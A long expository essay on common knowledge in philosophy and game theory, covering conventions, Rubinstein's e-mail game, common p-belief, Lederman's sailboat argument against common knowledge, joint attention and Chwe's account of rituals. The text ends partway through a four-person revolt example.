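In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) found an argument that avoids the problem for the centipede game itself. It assumes only common knowledge, at the start, that players choose rationally at the moves they actually reach. Suppose the game could reach move 3 under this assumption. Ann would stop there, so Bob would have known at move 2 that continuing would give him 3 instead of 4, and he would have stopped. The game therefore never gets past move 2. But then Ann knows at move 1 that continuing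 would give her 1 instead of 2, so she stops. The argument does not depend on what Bob would think after an impossible move, as Ann's choice does in the game where both players can get 3, so it does not work for that game.

### Common reasoning

All these models describe what players know about each other's choices, but not how they work it out. Cubitt and Sugden build on Lewis's theory to model this reasoning. Their players share a "common reason", made up of premises and rules of inference, so every conclusion comes with an argument that the players could follow. One premise is a standard of rational choice, such as maximising expected payoff. In the game with three deletions, the players can infer that R is not permissible for Column, then that D is not permissible for Row, and then that L is not permissible for Column.

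In Aumann's models, each action is either played at some state or played at none. In Cubitt and Sugden's account, common reason can show that an action is permissible, show that it is not, or do neither. This helps when the standard of rationality includes caution, which here requires players to give positive probability to every permissible action of the others and to no other action. Adding this requirement to Aumann's framework leads to contradictions in some games.

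In a simple case, three players, Ann, Bob and Carol, each choose between a safe and a risky action. The safe action always yields a payoff of 1. Ann's risky action also yields 1, unless Bob takes his risky action, in which case hers yields 0. Bob's payoff from the risky action depends on Carol's choice in the same way, and Carol's depends on Ann's.

If Bob's risky action is permissible, a cautious Ann must allow for it, so her own risky action is not permissible. If Bob's is not permissible, Ann's two actions are equally good, so her risky action is permissible. Ann's risky action is therefore permissible exactly when Bob's is not. Likewise, Bob's is permissible exactly when Carol's is not, and Carol's is permissible exactly when Ann's is not. Together, these conditions imply a contradiction, that Ann's risky action is permissible exactly when it is not.

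Some economists have avoided such paradoxes by changing how Aumann's models represent belief, for example by replacing certainty with near-certainty. Cubitt and Sugden point out that the changed models still don't represent the players' reasoning. In their own approach, a player can't reach a verdict on her own risky action until there is one on the next player's, so the circular argument can't begin. They prove that their models are consistent for every coherent standard of rationality, but consistent models can predict less. In this case, common reason permits everyone to play safe and gives no verdict on taking the risk.

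## Does coordination require common knowledge, or is something weaker enough?

Game theorists assume common knowledge to predict what players will do, but Lewis made it part of his definition of a convention. In his theory, conventions solve coordination problems. Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, describes these as situations with at least two equilibria, where people care much more about reaching an equilibrium than about which one it is. One of Lewis's examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes without warning. If both people rang back, they would find the line busy, and if both waited, the call would not resume. The residents' convention was that the original caller rang back.

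On Lewis's definition, a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if it meets five conditions, and it is common knowledge in the population that it does:

- Almost everyone conforms to it.
- Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
- People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, as long as almost everyone else does.
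- There is an alternative regularity about which they would have the same preference if almost everyone followed that instead.

The last condition makes conventions arbitrary. In Oberlin, the person who received the call could just as well have been the one to call back.

Lewis added the common knowledge clause to exclude cases in which people are mistaken about why others conform. For example, everyone might drive on the right because they expect others to, while each driver wrongly thinks that the others do so out of habit and would keep right whatever they expected others to do. The five conditions hold in this case, but Lewis did not want to call it a convention.

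Common knowledge would also end the regress facing Schelling's couple in the department store. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if it were common knowledge that both would go to the second floor, each would have a decisive reason to go there. This shows that common knowledge is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. If the husband is confident, for whatever reason, that his wife will be on the second floor, he should go there.

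### Conventions that nobody reasons about

Evolutionary game theorists explain conventions without assuming that people have beliefs about what others believe. Suppose 60% of drivers keep right and 40% keep left, and they meet at random. Those who keep right avoid trouble in 60% of their encounters, and those who keep left in only 40%. If drivers sometimes copy whoever has had fewer near misses, the share who keep right grows until almost everyone does. The convention then lasts because anyone who switches does worse.

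Ken Binmore thinks the definition of a convention should not mention common knowledge. He argues that Aumann's theory makes it almost impossible for anything to become common knowledge in a large society, yet large societies have plenty of conventions.

Sillari's and Cubitt and Sugden's reconstructions of Lewis offer an answer to the point about large societies. They take the common knowledge clause to require only reasons to believe, and even strangers on the road can have those at every level.

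Lewis's theory also explains how people recognise a new situation as another case of an old one, which the evolutionary story takes for granted. As Sugden points out, no two coordination problems are exactly alike, so following precedent requires an analogy. Past calls in Oberlin fit the rule "the caller rings back", but they fit "the caller rings back until tonight, and waits from then on" equally well. Lewis's answer is that people tend to find the same analogies natural and expect others to find them natural too.

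This is a good reason to think that conventions depend on shared ways of reasoning, but it doesn't show that people need endless levels of reasons to believe. Lewis relied on a tendency to repeat what worked before, which he did not try to justify as rational. He was also mainly explaining how conventions persist, not how they begin. His clause is therefore easier to defend as part of explaining why people have reason to conform than as a condition for successful coordination.

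### Rubinstein's e-mail game

The strongest argument that coordination requires common knowledge comes from a version of the coordinated attack problem in which the players are willing to take risks. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players, here called Ann and Bob, who each choose A or B. They are playing either game a or game b, and game a is more likely. Each pair of payoffs lists Ann's first, and L > M > 0.

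| Actions | Game a | Game b |
|---|---|---|
| Both play A | M, M | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays A, Bob plays B | 0, −L | 0, −L |
| Ann plays B, Bob plays A | −L, 0 | −L, 0 |
| Both play B | 0, 0 | M, M |

Ann and Bob both want to play the action that matches the game, but anyone who plays B alone loses L. Only Ann learns which game it is. If it is game b, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. Each computer automatically replies to every message it receives, and each message has the same small chance, ε, of being lost. Eventually a message is lost, and the exchange stops. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

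Let M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 1/10, so the computers send ten messages on average. If it were common knowledge that the players were in game b, they could both play B and get 1 each. Suppose instead that they have only the messages, and that Ann plays A when she knows it is game a.

- **Bob has sent nothing.** Either it is game a, or it is game b and Ann's first message got lost. Game a was more likely to begin with, and the silence makes it more likely still. There Ann plays A, so B would cost Bob 2 where A would earn him 1. In game b he can get at most 1 from B. He therefore plays A.
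- **Ann has sent one message.** Either it got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and Bob's reply got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. She has had no confirmation, so she gives the first possibility probability ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε), or 10/19. In that case Bob has sent nothing and plays A. Even if he would play B in the other case, B gives her only −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19 = −11/19 on average. A gives her 0, so she plays A.
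- **Bob has sent one message.** He too gives probability 10/19 to the loss of his own last message. In that case Ann has sent only one message and plays A, so he plays A.

The same reasoning applies to Ann after two messages, to Bob after two, and so on. At each step, the player thinks their own last message probably got lost. If it did, the other player is at an earlier step and plays A. Both players therefore play A however many messages they have exchanged. Even after a hundred deliveries, when they have about a hundred levels of knowledge that the game is b, they miss the outcome that is best for both.

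Making the network more reliable doesn't help. As ε shrinks, 1/(2 − ε) approaches 1/2 but stays above it, and since L is greater than M, even odds wouldn't justify playing B. In another equilibrium both players always play B, but they get nothing in game a.

### High probability at every level

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a different way to come close to common knowledge. They kept every level instead of cutting off the list, but lowered the confidence each level requires.

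An agent *p-believes* an event if she gives it probability at least p. An event is *evident p-belief* if everyone p-believes it whenever it holds. An event A is *common p-belief* at a state if that state belongs to some evident p-belief event F such that everyone p-believes A whenever F holds. Evident p-belief events replace the self-evident events used to define common knowledge.

This definition is equivalent to a list in which everyone p-believes A, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes A, and so on. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives a short proof. The wording of the list matters more for p-belief than for knowledge, because Ann can give probability 0.9 to each of two facts about Bob's beliefs but only 0.8 to both together. So listing "Ann p-believes that Bob p-believes A" and every longer chain separately gives a weaker notion than having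 each level refer to everyone at once. Morris (1999) shows that such differences can matter a great deal, and works out which notion is relevant to equilibrium, to players who repeatedly adjust to each other, and to agreement theorems.

According to Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996), Monderer and Samet's main result is that if a strict equilibrium exists when the payoffs of a finite game are common knowledge, it also exists when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1. An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by changing only her own action.

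The e-mail game's payoffs show why. In game b, a player who believes with probability q that the other will play B expects q − 2(1 − q) from playing B, which is at least 0 if q is at least 2/3. In general, the threshold is L/(L + M). Suppose there is an evident 2/3-belief event F, and that anyone who 2/3-believes F knows the game is b. Suppose also that each player plays B whenever they 2/3-believe F. Whenever F holds, both players 2/3-believe it and play B. So anyone who 2/3-believes F gives probability at least 2/3 to the other's playing B, and is right to play B too.

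In Oyama's general proof, the players first fix their actions in the cases where they p-believe such an event, then play any equilibrium of the game that remains. No player wants to change a fixed action, because it is best whatever the others do elsewhere. If common p-belief with p close to 1 is very likely, there is an equilibrium in which players almost always behave as they would with common knowledge.

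### Why more messages can make things worse

The e-mail exchange never produces common p-belief in game b for any p of at least 1/2. Suppose some evident p-belief event F contained only states where the game is b, and take the state in F with the fewest total messages sent. One player cannot tell this state from the state with one fewer message, and gives that second state a probability above 1/2. It is not in F, so this player gives F a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that F is evident p-belief.

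Many levels of knowledge do not help, because at each level one player still thinks that the last message probably failed to arrive. However long the exchange, the chain of doubts reaches back to the case where the game is a.

Morris and Shin point out that a single message works much better. Suppose Ann's computer sends one message in game b and Bob's never replies. If the message arrives, Bob knows that it has, and Ann believes with probability 1 − ε that it has. So "the message has arrived" is an evident (1 − ε)-belief event, and game b is common (1 − ε)-belief. With ε = 1/10, 1 − ε is 9/10, well above the threshold of 2/3. Ann can play B whenever the game is b, and Bob can play B whenever he gets the message.

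The difference arises because getting no reply is bad news when replies are automatic but means nothing when nobody expects one.

### How far can posteriors differ?

Common p-belief also gives an approximate version of Aumann's agreement theorem. Monderer and Samet proved that if people share a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) improved the bound to 1 − p. For p = 0.9, this lowers the bound from 0.2 to 0.1.

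To prove this, let F be the evident p-belief event that makes the posteriors common p-belief. Ann's posterior r must be the same at every state where she p-believes F, since otherwise she would be certain somewhere that the stated posteriors were wrong. These states form Ann's region, and r is the probability of the event in question given that region. At least a share p of her region also lies in Bob's region, the states where he p-believes F. If the event in question has probability x in the overlap, r is therefore at least px and at most px + (1 − p). The same limits apply to Bob's posterior, so the two differ by at most 1 − p.

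An example from Neeman shows that no smaller bound is possible. For p = 0.9, let states 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Ann's cells are {1,2} and {3}, and Bob's are {1} and {2,3}. At state 2, Ann gives the event {1,2} probability 1, and Bob gives it 0.9. These posteriors differ by 0.1, and they are common 0.9-belief because Ann and Bob both give state 2 itself probability 0.9.

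### Is it irrational to coordinate after a few messages?

In the e-mail game, playing B after several messages seems sensible, and experiments suggest that many people do so. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) concludes that the model is wrong about these people, rather than that they are irrational. The induction against playing B requires common certainty that both players are rational, because at each step one player relies on the other having gone through all the earlier steps. Without this assumption, rational players can coordinate.

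Lederman's model uses a variant of the game in which A is always better for each player in game a. In game b the payoffs are the same as in the example with M = 1 and L = 2, and ε is again 1/10. Ann and Bob can each be one of two types:

| Type | Believes the other player is | Plays B after sending at least |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless Ann | bold Bob, for certain | one message |
| Cautious Ann | bold Bob (60%) or cautious Bob (40%) | two messages |
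| Bold Bob | reckless Ann (60%) or cautious Ann (40%) | one message |
| Cautious Bob | cautious Ann, for certain | two messages |

Only reckless Ann is irrational. After one message she plays B even though she expects to lose 11/19 by doing so. Bold Bob thinks he is probably facing her, so after one message he expects to gain 7/19 from B. This makes it rational for cautious Ann to play B after two messages, and therefore also for cautious Bob.

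Suppose the players are in fact cautious Ann and cautious Bob. Both are rational, and each is certain that the other is rational. They coordinate on B once each has sent two messages. They lack only higher levels of certainty, since Ann thinks Bob may suspect her of being reckless. Lederman shows that longer chains of types allow the same result when certainty of rationality fails only at some higher level.

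Thomason (2021), in *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, objects that Lederman's treatment of the two generals ignores how much they stand to lose. They should stay in camp if defeat would be a catastrophe and victory only moderately good, and attack without sending any messages if defeat would be a minor inconvenience and victory a triumph. In cases between these, Thomason thinks, a general who was right not to attack before sending a message has no better reason to attack after seventeen messages. If he attacks anyway, he may be acting out of frustration, like a driver at a dark junction who keeps looking left and right and finally pulls out.

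The stakes do matter, including in Lederman's own model. For bold Bob to play B after one message, he must think it at least 37% likely that Ann is reckless if he loses 2 by playing B alone, and at least 83% likely if he loses 10. But Thomason is too quick to say that more messages give no further reason to attack. A general who has just received his fourth message knows that the other has received three. If he has good grounds to think that most people would attack after three, he has a reason to attack that he did not have at the start. For this he needs to be right about how other people behave, but he doesn't need common knowledge that they are rational.

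Thomason also suggests that people who coordinate may have common belief after all. On this view, a belief is something we take for granted when making a particular decision, and we do this less readily when the risk is higher. We normally assume that our accountant has received an e-mail, for example, but may stop assuming it when a large fine is at stake. A general who attacks after a few messages may likewise have decided to take common belief for granted. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because we could say that almost anyone who coordinates formed the belief at the last moment.

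In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) make messages voluntary and assume that sending or attending to them lowers a player's payoff. The game then has several equilibria, including one in which the players ignore messages and another in which the informed player sends a single message and both players act on it if it arrives. Because each confirmation lowers their payoff, players have a reason to stop confirming, which also protects them from the doubts that endless confirmations create. Rubinstein had already noticed that coordination becomes possible if the number of messages is limited, since the sender of the last one does not expect a reply.

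*Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) shows that the coordination failure in the original game persists when the timing is more realistic, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. It may also persist when players choose whether to communicate.

### Is ordinary common knowledge only probable?

Cédric Paternotte suggests that what people ordinarily call common knowledge is really common belief with a high probability. This would explain how a conversation can produce it even though the listener might have misheard. It also means that common knowledge can disappear as a group grows. If each person in a room has an independent 99% chance of hearing an announcement, someone who hears it can be 99% sure that everyone else did when there is one other person, but only about 37% sure when there are 99 others.

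Thomason rejects this approach because he thinks believing something means ruling out the alternatives, not giving them a low probability. A commuter planning her day assumes her car will start, and doesn't calculate the chance that it won't. People may well think this way, but common p-belief can still explain when acting on such assumptions is worth the risk.

### What each kind of coordination needs

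How close people must come to common knowledge to coordinate depends on whether they will follow a plan that goes against their own interests, and on how precisely they try to adjust their actions to each other's.

| Kind of coordination | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Following rules fixed in advance, with rare failures allowed | Reliable messages |
| Choosing among a few actions, when everyone shares the cost of failure | In some games, a high enough prior probability that acting together will pay |
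| Choosing among a few actions, when individuals bear their own losses | Common p-belief, with a threshold that depends on the payoffs |
| Adjusting an action along a continuous scale | Common knowledge of the facts people adjust to |
| Acting together with no possibility of failure | Common knowledge |

Computers and obedient soldiers belong in the first row. Even with endless automatic confirmations, they can follow the rule that Ann plays B in game b and Bob plays B if he has received at least one message. They then fail to coordinate only if the first message gets lost. In Rubinstein's game the rule breaks down because Ann abandons it when she gets no reply.

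Morris and Shin show that shared losses can also prevent this breakdown. Suppose two generals get 1 each if they attack an unprepared enemy together, and lose 9 each if only one attacks. Staying in camp is now risky too, so a general should attack if he gives probability at least 9/19 to the other's attacking. Because this threshold is below 1/2, a high prior probability that the enemy is unprepared guarantees that common p-belief of this is likely, provided the generals have a common prior. If the enemy is unprepared with probability 0.999, there is an equilibrium in which both attack with probability at least 0.99, however they communicate.

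Timing is harder for generals who bear their own losses than for obedient generals, who could accept a short period in which one fights alone. Suppose messages always arrive, either at once or after a short delay, with equal probability. Each general gains 1 for every second they attack together and loses more than 1 for every second he attacks alone. Each therefore wants to start no earlier than the other, and the first general wants to start later still, to allow for the possible delay. No pair of starting times satisfies both, so neither ever attacks.

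Even common p-belief with p very close to 1 may not be enough when people choose from a continuous range. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two generals meet every weekend on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but above all they want to stand close together. The local general sees the weather, while the visitor has a forecast that is wrong 1% of the time. Wet and dry weather are equally likely.

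Each general does best to stand at the average of the places where he expects the other to be. Let g be the distance between the local general's dry-weather and wet-weather spots, and h the distance between the visitor's spots for the two forecasts. Because each allows for a 1% chance that the forecast is wrong, g = 0.98h and h = 0.98g. Both equations hold only if g and h are 0, so the generals must meet at the same place whatever the weather. A more accurate forecast would not change this, as long as it was sometimes wrong.

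Morris and Shin infer that conventions of this kind have to be simple and make little use of what individuals privately know. Drivers, for example, keep to the right regardless of what they privately know, so they need only be confident enough that others will too.

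## Can human beings have common knowledge at all?

In theory, some kinds of coordination need full common knowledge, so it matters whether anyone ever has it. Philosophers have two reasons to doubt that anyone does. One is that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many beliefs. The other is that nobody knows exactly how things look to somebody else.

### Too many beliefs for one head

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark, quoted in Lederman's *Common Knowledge*, wrote in 1996 that common belief "obviously cannot represent people's mental states", because it would take an infinitely large mental capacity. Stopping after a few levels of belief can still leave many separate statements, such as "Ken believes that Maggy believes it". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 in the first four levels for two people, 120 for three and more than 11,000 for ten.

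The usual reply is that people already have infinitely many beliefs. Lederman, for example, knows that there is not exactly one unicorn, not exactly two, and so on for every number. A person can know that there are not exactly 6,342 unicorns without having thought about that number. These beliefs are implicit. A person has them because she would accept each one as soon as it came up, and they all follow from the simple belief that there are no unicorns.

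Common belief can have a simple source too, such as a single belief that refers to itself, as in Harman's definition. In *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, Sbardolini (2024) compares this with how we grasp the natural numbers from a rule that leads from each number to the next.

The comparison with unicorns is imperfect, because nobody can readily answer a question that contains fifty nested "knows that"s. Lederman cites experiments in which people did little better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. But the difficulty may lie only in the sentences. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, avoided such sentences. Their participants read stories in which, for instance, two neighbours both saw a car crash in front of them, then chose between commentators who disagreed about whether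 the neighbours could have beliefs about each other nested to any depth. When the neighbours had witnessed the event together, 63% of the answers endorsed the deeply nested beliefs, compared with 23% when one neighbour had only heard about it privately. People therefore seem to recognise that a public event supports any number of levels, although some wrongly think that private knowledge does too.

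Stalnaker thinks the endless hierarchy takes less mental effort than a shortened one. On his view, to believe something is to leave certain possibilities open and exclude the rest. Someone who believed six levels but not the seventh would have to keep open an intricate possibility in which only the seventh failed. Lederman doubts that keeping possibilities open takes any effort. He has no idea how many creatures live on other planets, which leaves infinitely many possibilities open without any mental strain.

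Even without Stalnaker's argument, the objection from finite minds is weak. It shows that nobody thinks through every level, which defenders of common knowledge from Lewis onwards have accepted. But the replies to the objection don't show that people *know* every level. Even a person with unlimited time and memory could lack the information to know some of them.

### A mast that looks 300 centimetres tall

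Alice and Bob are on a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with a boat picked at random from a collection with masts of various sizes. If the new mast is taller and both contestants press a button, each wins $1,000. If it isn't taller, or if only one of them presses, anyone who pressed pays $100. This time the new mast is 300 cm tall, and Alice and Bob can clearly see it and each other's faces. The fact that it is taller than 100 cm seems as public between them as any fact could be.

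In an article with the same title as his thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman argues that they nevertheless lack common knowledge of this. He assumes that they are perfect reasoners and that the hosts have publicly taught them how human eyesight works. "For all Alice knows, A" means that she does not know A to be false. With the 1 cm steps that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, the premises are:

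- Alice and Bob each know whatever follows logically from what they know, at least where it bears on the argument.
- When the mast looks r cm tall to one player, that player cannot rule out that it looks r − 1 cm tall to the other.
- Nor can that player rule out that its true height is r cm.

The argument requires all three to be common knowledge between them.

Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Alice. For all she knows, it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. She also knows that if it does, he cannot rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to her. So she cannot rule out that he cannot rule out 298. If she could, she would be able to infer that the mast does not look 299 cm tall to him, and she doesn't know that. The same reasoning works at every later step:

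| Number of steps | What the chain leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1 (for all Alice knows) | The mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob |
| 2 (for all Alice knows, for all Bob knows) | It looks 298 cm tall to Alice |
| 3 | It looks 297 cm tall to Bob |
| … | … |
| 200 | It looks 100 cm tall to Alice |
| 201 | It is 100 cm tall |

The 201st level of "everyone knows that the mast is taller than 100 cm" is therefore false. Lederman himself uses larger steps, lowering the height by 3% each time, because he supposes that people judge which of two objects is taller with 80% accuracy when the heights differ by 3%. The mast then looks shorter than 100 cm after 37 steps, since 0.97³⁷ × 300 is about 97.2. If "looks 300 cm tall" seems too vague, the players can write down their best estimates instead.

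Alice lacks information about what Bob sees, and more brainpower would not supply it. The argument therefore also applies to theories designed so that real people don't have to work through the infinite list. Gilbert's smooth reasoners, for example, have unlimited time and memory, but each still sees the mast only from their own viewpoint.

Lederman's argument against common knowledge assumes that certain facts are common knowledge. He takes this assumption from his opponents, who hold that whatever is public among perfect reasoners is common knowledge among them. The hosts made the facts about eyesight public, and it is also public that the mast is taller than 100 cm. His opponents must therefore accept both as common knowledge, but the chain shows that they cannot both be common knowledge.

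Lederman extends the argument by varying width, curvature and colour as well as height. After enough steps, Alice and Bob do not even have common knowledge that they are looking at a sailboat, since it might be a giant piece of canvas. A series of small changes could also turn the way Alice looks to Bob into the way a rock looks. Rocks know nothing, so the chain would reach a case where Alice knows nothing, and then they could have no common knowledge at all. Lederman admits that this requires people to have public information about the exact limits of their perception, which they rarely have, if ever. His argument undermines a frequent reason for believing in common knowledge, that nothing in principle stops people from reaching ever higher levels, but it does not prove that common knowledge never occurs.

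### Missing masts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Immerman replied in 2021 that people often know that certain in-between values do not occur. For example, Alice and Bob might know that thieves have taken every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm tall.

This is not enough by itself, because a 300 cm mast could still look 299 cm tall to Bob. There must also be a limit to how much people misjudge heights. Suppose a mast never looks more than 20 cm taller or shorter than it is. Masts of 100 cm or less then never look taller than 120 cm, and masts of 300 cm or more never look shorter than 280 cm, so both players can tell the two kinds apart. Whenever the mast is at least 300 cm tall, both know that it is. This event is therefore self-evident, which makes it common knowledge when it holds. The chain stops at 280 cm, because if the mast looks 280 cm tall to one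 player, that player knows that it doesn't look 279 cm tall to the other.

Without the theft, a mast that looks 280 cm tall to Bob might really be 280 cm tall. It could then look 260 cm tall to Alice, and the chain would continue downwards.

Immerman's reply therefore works where there is a wide enough gap, but in the original game nobody has told the players that any sizes are missing. That one case refutes the claim that whatever is public among perfect reasoners is common knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary life, where gaps are common and a restaurant guest, for example, seldom has to consider objects halfway between a waiter and a coat stand.

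However, the gap must also be common knowledge. If Alice suspects that Bob has not heard about the theft, the chain can start again. Lederman could also ask how they learned of the theft, and apply his argument to the sounds of the announcement. A defender would have to answer that there are gaps between kinds of sounds too, since few noises fall between a spoken sentence and a dog's bark. That answer is plausible, but it explains one piece of common knowledge by assuming another.

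### Alice on her own

Timothy Williamson used a similar chain in 1992 to argue about what a single person knows. He holds that knowledge requires a margin for error. On a simple version of this view, Alice knows that the mast is taller than 100 cm only if a mast 1 cm shorter would also be taller than 100 cm. To know that she knows this, she would have to know it even if the mast were 1 cm shorter, which requires another centimetre of height. If the mast is 300 cm tall, no margin is left by the 200th "she knows that". Williamson therefore rejects positive introspection.

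Several philosophers, including Stalnaker, resist this by suggesting that knowing something may already involve knowing that one knows it. No similar reply works against Lederman, because each step in his chain moves from one person's knowledge to the other's. Alice can know something without Bob knowing that she knows it, since he may never have heard of her. Lederman also gives a model in which his premises hold even though Alice and Bob each know that they know whatever they know.

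A defender of common knowledge must therefore deny that the premise about how the mast looks to the other person always holds. Immerman rejects it where there are gaps. Sbardolini rejects it for all ideally rational people, who in his view always know that things do not look slightly different to each other. He accepts that ordinary people lack this knowledge, and concludes that only ideally rational people can have common knowledge. Such people are not just simplified versions of us, because in the e-mail game, adding finite levels of knowledge never brings the players closer to what they would do with common knowledge. Sbardolini's view saves the theorems but makes applying them to human beings much harder to justify.

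Replacing knowledge with probability avoids the premise about reasoning, because someone can be 90% sure of each of two things without being 90% sure of both. But it doesn't clearly help in the original game. Suppose masts of all heights are equally common, and take any cut-off above 100 cm. If the mast looks exactly as tall as the cut-off to one player, that player gives only about an even chance that it looks at least that tall to the other. So "It looks taller than the cut-off to both of us" is not an evident p-belief event for any p much above 1/2.

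*Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* explains the openness using Lewis's reasons to believe instead of common knowledge. Alice has reason to believe that *if* the mast is 299 cm tall, Bob has reason to believe it is between 298 and 300 cm. But she has no reason to believe that it *is* 299 cm tall, even though she cannot rule it out. Lederman's chain relies on possibilities like this, which are not reasons to believe, so both players can still have reason to believe at every level that the mast is taller than 100 cm. This explains well why the height seems public, but on this account the height is not common knowledge in the strict sense.

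### A quarrel at the next table

Jane Heal illustrated this openness in 1978 with two scenes of a pair dining in a restaurant. In the first, a loud quarrel breaks out at the next table, and one diner catches the other's eye and grimaces. In the second, one diner drops a piece of potato and tries to retrieve it discreetly, and the other notices but politely pretends not to. Both know about the potato, but only the quarrel is "completely open, public". Heal called this openness common knowledge. Lederman calls it public information, to distinguish it from the endless hierarchy.

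Heal's scenes do not show that openness requires every level, because the potato case lacks even the second: the clumsy diner doesn't know that the other one noticed. A series of cases by Dan Greco gives a stronger argument. A professor offers her students a prize if they all write down the same American state, and announces that she grew up in Maine. In a second version, she whispers to each student, as a secret, that she grew up in Maine. In a third, she whispers to each that she has told everyone, but that nobody else knows she has. Each further version can add a level without making the fact open, so no finite number of levels seems to be enough.

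Lederman points out that readers soon lose track of such whispers and may doubt that the students could follow them. If the students couldn't, they would lack the extra levels. The whispers might also fail to create openness just because they are so strange. He imagines students with infinitely fast minds who receive a secret message for every level, with each message arriving after half the previous delay. They would have the whole hierarchy, but some people may feel that the fact is still not out in the open.

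If that feeling is right, the hierarchy is not sufficient for openness, and the sailboat example suggests that it is not necessary either. In that case, it is better to treat the hierarchy as a precise replacement for Heal's notion than as an analysis of it. Lederman goes further and doubts that open situations have any interesting psychological feature in common. The answers De Freitas and colleagues collected give some reason to disagree, since people treated jointly witnessed events differently from facts learned in private.

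### Looking together and talking

When a parent and a child look at a dog and each checks that the other is looking too, they are in joint attention. Christopher Peacocke and John Campbell have suggested that this involves common knowledge or something like it. Lederman thinks it is enough for joint attention that people look back and forth between the object and each other's eyes in a characteristic pattern.

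An invented case suggests that eye movements alone are not enough for joint attention. Two people in different rooms watch the same race, and each can see the other's face on a screen. Each wrongly believes that their own camera is off. Their eyes move in the right pattern, and each knows that the other is watching, but they are not watching together. They lack only the third level, because neither knows that the other knows they are watching. Joint attention may therefore require some knowledge of what the other person knows, but not every level of it.

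Stalnaker introduced the idea of common ground in 1978 for what the people in a conversation take for granted together. Each utterance relies on it and adds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example "She did it", which makes little sense unless it is settled who "she" is and what "it" was. Linguists and philosophers usually take common ground to be roughly what the speakers commonly know or believe. If Lederman is right, conversations in which something like the sailboat comes up have less common ground than this theory assumes.

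Lederman suggests that two levels of mutual knowledge may be enough for interpreting such expressions. A fact could then be common ground without it being common ground that it is, because the latter would take four levels. Common ground would also fail to obey some logical laws that Stalnaker considers important, but Lederman knows of no well-confirmed theory of language that needs them. Levinson (2026), in *Why speech acts can't be reduced to matters of context change*, calls common ground invaluable for many purposes in linguistics but considers current concepts of it very underdeveloped.

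Real speakers also check that they have understood each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a recorded exchange in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She asks, "Have a car?", and waits for him to say yes before answering that they don't. She could also have asked whether he had understood her question, but people stop checking once they understand each other "well enough for current purposes".

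## How do people behave when a fact becomes public?

People act differently after a public event, though philosophers can doubt that it ever gives them common knowledge in the strict sense. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that many ceremonies exist to create common knowledge. Nearly everyone at a coronation already knows who the new king is, but the ceremony lets his subjects see one another watching, so each of them can expect the rest to obey him. This aim also helps explain why rituals are so repetitive. Repeating a refrain gives listeners no new information about its content, but everyone who hears it again can be surer that nobody missed it.

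Chwe explains the habit of gathering in circles in the same way, since people who face inwards can see each other paying attention. *Beyond unison* (2026), a paper about making music together, agrees that people in a circle can each see that the others see them. Whether they have common knowledge in the strict sense is treated there as a further question, and the paper's main argument doesn't require that they do.

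Chwe rejects the common scholarly practice of assigning ritual to the study of culture and self-interest to economics. In a passage Postrel quotes in *From weddings to football, the value of communal activities*, Chwe writes that even a narrowly rational person "must form common knowledge" to solve a coordination problem.

### Paying extra for a big audience

Chwe's figures come from television advertising. People want some products, such as beer, cars and sneakers, partly because other people want them, and Chwe calls these "social goods". Their makers want each viewer to know that millions of others are seeing the same advertisement. According to Nyhan's (2005) summary, companies that sell social goods pay a premium to advertise on popular shows. The Super Bowl is the extreme case, and Apple used it to introduce the Macintosh in 1984, when buyers had reason to care whether enough other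 people would buy one too.

The prices fit Chwe's theory but don't rule out a simpler explanation. One very popular show reaches people who watch little else, while twenty small ones may reach the same viewers several times over. This could explain why advertisers pay extra for a big audience. Makers of social goods such as beer and cars might be especially willing to pay it because their products also sell to a large share of the public.

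### Four people who might revolt

Chwe also models how friendships affect protest. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan are all willing to revolt, but each will do so only if sure that at least two others will too. They all know who is friends with whom. Each knows whether his or her own friends are willing, but not whether anyone else is.

First let the friendships form a square: Ann and Bob, Bob and Carol, Carol and Dan, Dan and Ann. Ann knows that she, Bob and Dan are willing, so she knows there are enough rebels. The other three know this too. Still, nobody revolts:

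- For all Ann knows, Carol is unwilling.
- In that case Bob would know it, and a revolt would need Ann, Bob and Dan. Bob doesn't know whether Dan is willing, so he would stay at home.
- Ann therefore cannot be sure of Bob, and without Carol and Bob there are too few rebels. She stays at home.

The same reasoning applies to everyone. They all know that at least three people are willing, but they don't all know that they all know it.

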